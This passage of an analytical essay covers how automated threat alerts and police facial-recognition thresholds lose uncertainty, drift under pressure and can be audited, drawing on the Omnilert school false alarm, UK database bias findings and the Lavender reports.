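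- **7:04 pm:** Omnilert issued an alert for review.
- **7:05–7:06 pm:** The school system's executive director of safety, a safety manager and a police department representative reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- **7:17 pm:** The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours.
- **7:23 pm:** The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a "suspicious person with a weapon".

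Police drew their guns on a 16-year-old student who had been holding a bag of crisps. They found no weapon.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and reported in November 2025. According to The Banner, a local news outlet, the office found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, not just the bag. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. Enlarging the image on a phone could make someone miss the cancellation message. The principal noticed the message only after police had cleared the school grounds.

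Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people get alerts, having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training staff and police twice a year. The school system accepted the recommendations. Investigators could not confirm that administrators had attended training before the system went live, because nobody produced attendance logs.

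The office also concluded that the software "did not show any bias", since it analyzes moving objects and doesn't use race or gender. But software that doesn't use race can still have different false-alarm rates across racial groups. The student's grandfather separately asked whether the principal would have called the police about White students, but one incident isn't enough evidence to tell.

On 17 November 2026, the student and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials. The court has not ruled on their allegations. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises the complaint's account of the stop. At least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards the four boys, several with guns drawn. The officers ordered the boys to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. They found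 nothing, and one officer remarked, "It's the Omnilert."

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, sets out their case in *Omnilert*. It alleges that Omnilert's reviewers missed the software's error, and that the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot without checking whether the alert was still active. The students want damages and an order stopping the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for checking alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. The company has maintained that its system worked as designed because it detected a possible threat and sent it to people for review.

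### Where the uncertainty was lost

The software's output was uncertain, but that uncertainty was lost over several steps, and the report that reached the responding officers described a person with a weapon.

| Handover | What the recipient got | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Software to Omnilert's reviewers | An image with a 90% probability of a gun, according to the lawsuit | How often such scores are right |
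| Omnilert to school staff and police | An alert with pictures and video | How rarely such alerts need police |
| Principal to the school's officer | A report of the alert, with a screenshot according to the lawsuit | The cancellation |
| School's officer and precinct to patrol officers | A suspicious person with a weapon | Any sign of doubt |

The system's record is very different from the 90% figure. Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded to the county's schools over two years, fewer than 1% required notifying police. For every 10,000 objects flagged, about 400 alerts would therefore reach the schools, and fewer than four of those would require notifying police.

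The lawsuit calls this a false positive rate above 99%. Matthews points out that the software may have misidentified objects less often than that, because some alerts involved replica guns or things that deserved a closer look. But police need to know whether there is a danger, and a replica that staff have already identified is not one. Alerts with a score of 90% may also be right more often than the average alert, but we can't tell from the reported figures.

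The officers who went to Kenwood were responding to a canceled alert, and the cancellation should have lowered the estimate much further. Suppose 1% of forwarded alerts are real, and the school system's reviewers wrongly cancel 5% of the real alerts and correctly cancel 99% of the false ones. An alert they confirm then has a 49% chance of being real, compared with about 1 in 2,000 for an alert they cancel.

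The three reviewers looked at the image, disagreed with the software and cancelled the alert within two minutes, so this was not the usual form of automation bias. Their review worked as well as a second-stage review can, but the original alert stayed on other people's phones, where it could still start a police response.

Sending alerts to many people makes such a failure more likely. If each of 15 recipients had a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing a cancellation and calling the police, 3,000 cancelled alerts would lead to four or five mistaken calls. With three recipients, there would be about one. But with a shorter list, a real alert may go unread if the few people on it are busy.

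### Which safeguards would help?

Making cancellations binding would have been the most direct way to prevent the stop at Kenwood. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law recommends logging cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system, having dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers, and requiring the designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. At Kenwood, the principal's report came eleven minutes after the cancellation, so a dispatcher would have had time to find the cancellation.

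Reviewers will sometimes cancel an alert about a real threat. With the error rates above, 10,000 forwarded alerts would include 100 real ones, and the reviewers would cancel five of them along with 9,801 false ones. Sending armed officers to every cancelled alert would mean about 1,960 needless responses for each real threat. Under a better rule, officers would respond at once to new evidence, such as a witness seeing a gun. If someone has only taken a second look at the same picture, the alert should go back to the reviewers.

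#### Sending the picture and a probability

A picture helps if the person receiving it can recognise a mistake. But when an alert is false, the software has misclassified that same picture, so an officer who also thinks it shows a gun has not confirmed the alert independently. The principal at Kenwood had the picture and the video and still reported the alert. Police later showed the picture to the student, who disagreed that the object looked like a gun.

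A raw probability could make things worse. An officer who reads "90%" will expect a gun nine times out of ten, but that expectation may be wrong unless someone has calibrated the score on alerts from that school system. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that describing the source of advice as highly competent affects how people use the advice, and a high score may have a similar effect.

#### Stating how often alerts are right

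It would be more useful to tell officers how often alerts of the same kind have been real, with separate figures for alerts that reviewers have confirmed, cancelled or not yet seen. A single figure for all alerts would be too high for cancelled ones and too low for confirmed ones. Dispatchers should also say that the report came from software, as the Lawyers' Committee recommends, so that officers don't assume a witness saw a gun.

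Johnson and colleagues make a similar proposal for emergency calls, in which dispatchers would ask callers how confident they are and pass the answer on. Officers could then match their response to the likelihood of a threat as well as its severity. Gillooly (2020) studied how call-takers assess risk and also concluded that preserving uncertainty might keep police from over- or underestimating an incident. Neither study shows that officers would use a stated rate correctly. In Johnson and colleagues' task, people adjusted in the right direction without knowing the exact rate, but many people neglect base rates even when they have them.

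Accurate figures also carry a risk for officers. In the table at the start of this section, an officer who expects a gun only 1% of the time fails to shoot half of the people who have one. Officers can reduce both errors by gathering more evidence before they come close, for example by asking the school to check the live camera or by watching from behind cover. The case for taking that time is strong when an alert is very unlikely to be real. Officers don't have that time when someone is already shooting, but then they also don't need the alert to know there is a danger.

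#### Judging before seeing the machine's view

Asking people to judge first is meant to keep their judgement independent. Holbrook and colleagues' participants did judge first, and most still changed their answers when the robot disagreed. The study had no group that saw the robot's answer before judging, so judging first may have reduced the bias, but it didn't remove it. The first judgement would protect people better if it constrained the final decision. For example, if a reviewer decides there is no gun before seeing the software's score, the score alone shouldn't be enough to change the decision. A second reviewer who has seen neither answer could settle the disagreement.

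Even when reviewers judge a case without seeing the AI's score, the scores they saw on earlier cases may still influence them. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments in which people sorted images with help from a biased AI. They kept making its errors after the help stopped, and the bias spread to ambiguous cases. Supervisors could check for this by regularly giving reviewers old cases with known answers and no score attached.

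Patrol officers can't judge first in the same way, because they already expect a gun when they are sent to a school where one has been reported. Someone at a screen has to make the independent judgement before the police leave, and the officers have to get the result before they arrive.

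## Keep the threshold from moving under pressure

Any figure for how often alerts are right goes out of date when the threshold changes. *Threshold drift* is a change over time in how much evidence a flag requires, whether or not anybody decided on it. Managers may lower a threshold because they want more leads, or because the public knows the system recently missed someone. Reviewers may start to accept weaker evidence or demand stronger evidence without noticing. Even if the setting stays the same, new software or a different mix of people may change what a given score means.

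### The UK police database

British police forces can search the Police National Database with a picture from a security camera or a phone. The software compares the face with about 19 million custody photographs and lists those that score above a threshold. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 searches a month.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested this software, made by Cognitec, against about 180,000 photographs. The hit rate is the share of searches for people in the test database that found the right person. The false-alarm rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that returned at least one wrong person.

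| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate, everyone | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

A false match harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the crime-scene picture. The two are usually of the same sex and ethnicity.

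The Home Office received draft findings of bias in March 2024, according to *Police*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026). Police chiefs were told in September, according to internal documents reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey). The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold, which made the bias much smaller but cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit", and the council reversed its decision a month later. The council knew it was giving up a reduction in bias by race, age and sex, because the documents acknowledged that reduction.

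At 25,000 searches a month, the stricter setting would have removed about 10,500 results. The published figures don't show how many of those were correct. On the laboratory's photographs, even a threshold of 0.90 kept 92% of the true matches. If crime-scene pictures gave similar scores, almost all the lost results were false. But the laboratory used mostly clear photographs, and blur can lower the score of a correct match too. If half the people searched for were in the database, and the change cut the hit rate from 90% to 27% and the false-alarm rate from 22% to 1%, the share of searches returning a result would again fall from 56% to 14%, but three-quarters of the lost results would have been correct. The forces had reason to worry about missed suspects, but they couldn't tell from the number of leads whether the lost results were mostly correct or mostly false.

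The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold police were using, but the Home Office reports that the software finds over 99% of people who are in the database "at the operational setting". In the laboratory's results, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the false-alarm rate for Black women was at least 9.9%. The police database is about a hundred times larger than the test database, which would raise the false-alarm rate further.

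#### The defence, and the reaction of regulators

The Home Office defends the searches by saying that the software never makes the decision. A trained operator examines each possible match, an investigating officer checks it again, and police must treat it as intelligence and look for other evidence before acting. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to the council's documents, but nobody knows how many people police questioned by mistake.

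Human review removes errors, but reviewers here are likely to make the same mistakes as the software. The software searches 19 million faces for the ones most like the suspect's, so its false matches tend to be people a human would also confuse with the suspect.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only a week before it responded. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), it called it "disappointing" that nobody had mentioned the problem earlier, despite regular meetings, and asked the Home Office for urgent clarity. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, concluded that police had been using the technology without adequate safeguards. The commissioners demanded that policing not be left to "mark its own homework", according to Biometric Update's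 *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias*.

#### What followed in 2026

In March 2026, Jones said that one chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on the council's behalf, and that the Home Office issues no guidance on thresholds. The government had committed £26 million to a national system that uses a new algorithm made by Idemia. Police had not yet tested the algorithm in operation. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that the laboratory's tests of it found a hit rate of 100% and no false matches for any group, at thresholds from 3052 to 3981.

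These results are much better, but they hold for that range of thresholds and for the laboratory's photographs. If poor crime-scene images produce few leads at those thresholds, forces will have the same reason to ask for a lower threshold as they had in 2024.

The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, reported on these searches of old images, known as retrospective facial recognition (RFR), in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, quotes the inspectors' finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some made too few other enquiries before acting on a match, and in a small number of cases officers relied on the results so heavily that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still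 more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The Home Office's case for tolerating a biased low threshold relied on officers checking the matches, so their failures to do so undermine it.

A week earlier, the government had promised a new law. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent body with powers to monitor how police use the technology and enforce standards. It is not settled whether that body will have to approve a change of threshold.

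### Lavender and the demand for targets

Demand for more flags had much graver consequences in one account of the war in Gaza. *Lavender* (Yuval Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said that the system scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that at its peak it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

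The officers described a threshold that kept changing. The number of people marked depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative, and a broader definition brought in police officers and civil defence workers. One officer recalled constant pressure to produce more targets, and said that on days without enough of them the army attacked "at a lower threshold". Broadening the definition and lowering the cut-off both add names to the list, but an audit can miss the effect of a broader definition. Auditors who use the new definition will count a marked police officer as a hit, so the measured false-alarm rate may not rise.

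According to the officers, a manual check of several hundred names early in the war found the system about 90% accurate, and the army then approved wide use of its lists. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. If 10% of 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people would be wrongly listed. If a lower cut-off added 10,000 less certain names and only half were right, the share of correct names would fall from 90% to about 81%, and the figure from the earlier check would no longer apply.

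The Israeli military denied the central claim in a statement that the Guardian published in April 2024. It said it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

Later that month, the Guardian reported on a recording of a 2023 lecture by the head of data science and AI in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. The speaker described software that starts from known militants, looks for people who resemble them, ranks the results and applies a threshold. He said the unit had used it during the fighting in 2021 and that people, not the software, made the decisions. The lecture is hard to reconcile with a denial that the army predicts who is a militant. The claim that officers lowered the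 threshold in 2023 still rests on the accounts of anonymous officers, and there is no published record of the settings to check them against.

### After a visible miss

A miss that becomes public creates pressure to lower the threshold, as when OpenAI loosened its criteria for referring users to police. One miss is weak evidence for lowering it, but several can be strong evidence. Suppose a system with a hit rate of 80% faces ten threats a year. It will miss two a year on average, and at least one in 89% of years. Five or more misses would happen by chance in only about 3% of years, so they would be good evidence that the hit rate has fallen.

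If a miss exposes a badly worded rule, as the Tumbler Ridge case did, officials should correct that rule. Lowering the threshold for everyone would add false alarms and might not catch the next such attacker. Officials may also decide after an attack that misses are worse than they had thought. They should then change the cost ratio openly instead of presenting the new threshold as a technical correction.

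### Rare threats change the people who look for them

Reviewers' standards can move even without pressure. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search cluttered pictures, somewhat like luggage X-rays, for a tool. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

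Fleck and Mitroff (2007) challenged this in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*. When they let people correct their previous answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. They argued that people who had answered "no" many times in a row were pressing the key before they had finished looking, and often knew it. But in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found that the effect persisted with more realistic luggage images, even when people could correct themselves. They concluded that people had become more reluctant to say "yes" but no worse at seeing the target, which in signal detection terms means that c had risen and d′ had not fallen.

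The effect also appears among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read just those 100 cases in one session, so that half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found what looks like the opposite in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. In their first experiment, people judged whether each of 1,000 dots was blue or purple. As the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 6%, people began calling some dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Warning people about the change, or paying them to stay consistent, did not prevent this shift. In another experiment, people judged 800 computer-generated faces that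 ranged from very threatening to not threatening. As threatening faces became rarer, people began to call milder faces threatening.

Rarity made Wolfe's searchers stricter and Levari's judges more lenient. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), a joint study, suggests that feedback may explain the difference. When people learned after each answer whether it was right, they became stricter as targets became rarer, but without that feedback they became more lenient. The kind of picture also affected the result. Levari (2022) later reported that the change in concepts can disappear under some conditions, and explained the change by people's tendency to judge each item against the range of others they have seen. We therefore can't assume that the 2018 result holds for every rare threat.

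Reviewers' thresholds in the two jobs may therefore drift in opposite directions. A bag screener who orders a search soon learns whether it found a weapon. It almost never does, so the screener may start to demand more evidence before ordering another. An employee who reads alarming chatbot conversations rarely learns what the user did next. If those conversations become milder over time, the employee may start to escalate ones that would have seemed harmless a year earlier. Neither prediction comes from a study of such staff, but both are easy to test by giving reviewers some old cases again.

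### When the same setting means something else

A threshold's effect can change even when no one changes the setting or their judgment of what it should be. A switch from Cognitec's software to Idemia's would be obvious, because Cognitec's thresholds are below 1 and Idemia's are above 3,000. A routine update can be harder to notice, because the scale may look the same. The police database was still running version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when the current version was 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec says the later versions match faces more accurately and with much less bias. If so, an update would probably change the error rates at any fixed threshold.

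The mix of people searched matters as much. The National Physical Laboratory estimated that, at a threshold of 0.70, 34% of searches for people not in the database would return a false match if the searches were spread evenly across six groups by sex and ethnicity, but 13% would if they were distributed in line with police arrest numbers.

Instructions to staff can change the mix of searches. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025) reports that the inspectorate told forces to search the database before closing any investigation that had a usable image. Such a rule would add searches from cases that officers had thought hopeless, probably with worse pictures. Picture quality alone can have a large effect. Scottish inspectors blamed poor custody photographs for a match rate of only 2%, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial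 recognition matches to 2%*.

### Diagnose the cause from an audit

Suppose an audit finds that a system has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, and a year later the rates are 90% and 6%. The formulas for d′ and c show whether the system has improved or its threshold has only dropped. The table compares that result with the results other changes would have produced.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
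|---|---|---|---|---|
| First audit | 80% | 2% | 2.90 | 0.61 |
| Second audit | 90% | 6% | 2.84 | 0.14 |
| All scores rise by half a standard deviation | 91% | 6% | 2.90 | 0.11 |
| Only harmless cases score higher, by the same amount | 80% | 6% | 2.40 | 0.36 |
| Threats score lower, by the same amount | 63% | 2% | 2.40 | 0.86 |

Between the two audits, d′, which measures the ability to tell threats from harmless cases, hardly changed, but c, which measures where the threshold sits, fell by almost half a standard deviation. A manager who reported only the higher hit rate would make a lower threshold look like a better detector.

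The third row is almost the same as the second audit, but it was caused by an update that raised every score. The auditor can't tell such an update from a deliberate change to the threshold using error rates alone, so they also need a record of the settings and software versions. In the last two rows, c changes because one of the humps has moved, while the threshold has stayed where it was. A change in c is evidence of a moved threshold only if d′ has stayed about the same.

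These estimates are also subject to chance. If each audit used 100 threats and 1,000 harmless cases, the fall in c would be 0.47, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.7. The change in d′ could be anywhere from a loss of about 0.55 to a gain of about 0.43, so we can be more confident that the threshold moved than that ability stayed the same. With only 20 threats in each audit, the fall in c could be due to chance.

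Even exact rates can mislead if the score distributions have unequal spreads. The laboratory's results for Cognitec give a d′ of 3.3 at a threshold of 0.70 and 4.8 at 0.85, for the same software on the same photographs. An auditor who saw only those two pairs of rates would conclude that the software had become much better. It is safer to keep the raw scores from the first audit, draw the whole ROC curve from them and check whether the new rates fall on it.

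The auditor should compare human reviewers' answers on identical cases. If the software starts sending them harder cases, their error rates will rise even if their standards stay the same.

### Four ways to hold a threshold in place

*Seeded test cases* are cases with known answers that supervisors mix into the normal work, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. Of the four methods, only this one measures hits and false alarms directly. The cases have to be rare enough not to change reviewers' expectations, so they accumulate slowly, and the hospital needed nine months for 100. Some cases should stay the same from year to year so that results can be compared, but others should be new because staff may learn to recognise the repeated ones. Seeding can also correct drift. In the 2007 experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped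 people keep a good threshold when targets became rare again.

A flag-rate chart takes less work, because it plots only the number of flags each week. If a system with the first audit's error rates screens 10,000 cases a week, ten of them threats, it will produce about 208 flags. If the cases are independent, the weekly count will nearly always fall between 165 and 251. With the second audit's rates, the system would produce about 608 flags, and the change would be visible on the chart in the first week. Real threats alone could cause that rise only if they jumped from 10 to over 500 a week.

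The limits on the chart should stay fixed. If flags rose by 1% a week, they would cross the upper limit after about 19 weeks, but limits recalculated every month would rise with them, and the chart might never show the trend. A chart also can't identify the cause of a change. CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, reports in *Facial recognition technology* (2026) that inspectors counted 291,341 police searches of old images in the year to March 2026, and that 74% returned at least one possible match, up from 56% in 2024. A lower threshold could explain the rise, but so could better pictures, a larger database or a different way of counting.

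A change log supplies the missing explanation. For live face matching, the British government already publishes much of what such a log needs. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* gives the threshold, the length of the watchlist, the number of faces and the number of incorrect alerts for each deployment. At the port of Holyhead, the threshold was 0.64 in both deployments that month, but the watchlist grew from 1,942 entries to 4,867, enough to make a false alert about two and a half times as likely for each passer-by. A log for the police database should also record who changed a setting, why, what effect they expected and when they will check for it. An agency that fears the log would help people evade a detector can withhold it from the public, but should still show it to a regulator.

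Outside approval is useful because the people who want more flags often control the threshold. In 2024 the forces that wanted leads complained to a council of police chiefs, and nobody outside policing had to agree. An approver who isn't judged on the number of leads could have asked how many of the lost leads were correct. Approval would do little without audit figures to check the answer, which is why the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) calls for all forces to test routinely for bias, including bias from the make-up of a watchlist. The ICO's audits of five forces led to 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

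### When a change is justified

A threshold should move when there is evidence that the base rate, the harm caused by errors or the detector has changed. A demand for more flags is not evidence of any of these changes. New software needs a new threshold because keeping the old number would change who gets flagged.

Anyone who proposes a lower threshold should estimate how much good and harm the extra flags will do. In the audit example, suppose one case in 1,000 is a threat. Moving from the first set of rates to the second adds one correct flag for every 400 false ones, so the change does more good than harm only if missing a threat is more than 400 times as bad as a false alarm. The police chiefs' council could have made the same calculation in 2024 by taking a few hundred old searches in which police had since confirmed who was in the picture and running them at both thresholds. It could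 then have counted, for each group, how many suspects and how many innocent people the higher threshold removed from the results. The reversal might have passed that test for some crimes, such as murder, but not for others.

Suffolk Police keeps its live face-matching threshold at 0.55 or above unless someone justifies a lower one to the authorising officer. PoliticsHome's *Home Office keep no record police use live facial recognition* quotes the force's example of a search for suspects immediately after a terrorist attack. That is a sound reason to lower the threshold, since a suspect is far more likely to be among the people near the scene than in an ordinary crowd. But the lower threshold should apply only to the suspects' pictures, because everyone else on the watchlist is no more likely to be there than the day before. It should also expire after a few hours unless the officer renews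 it.
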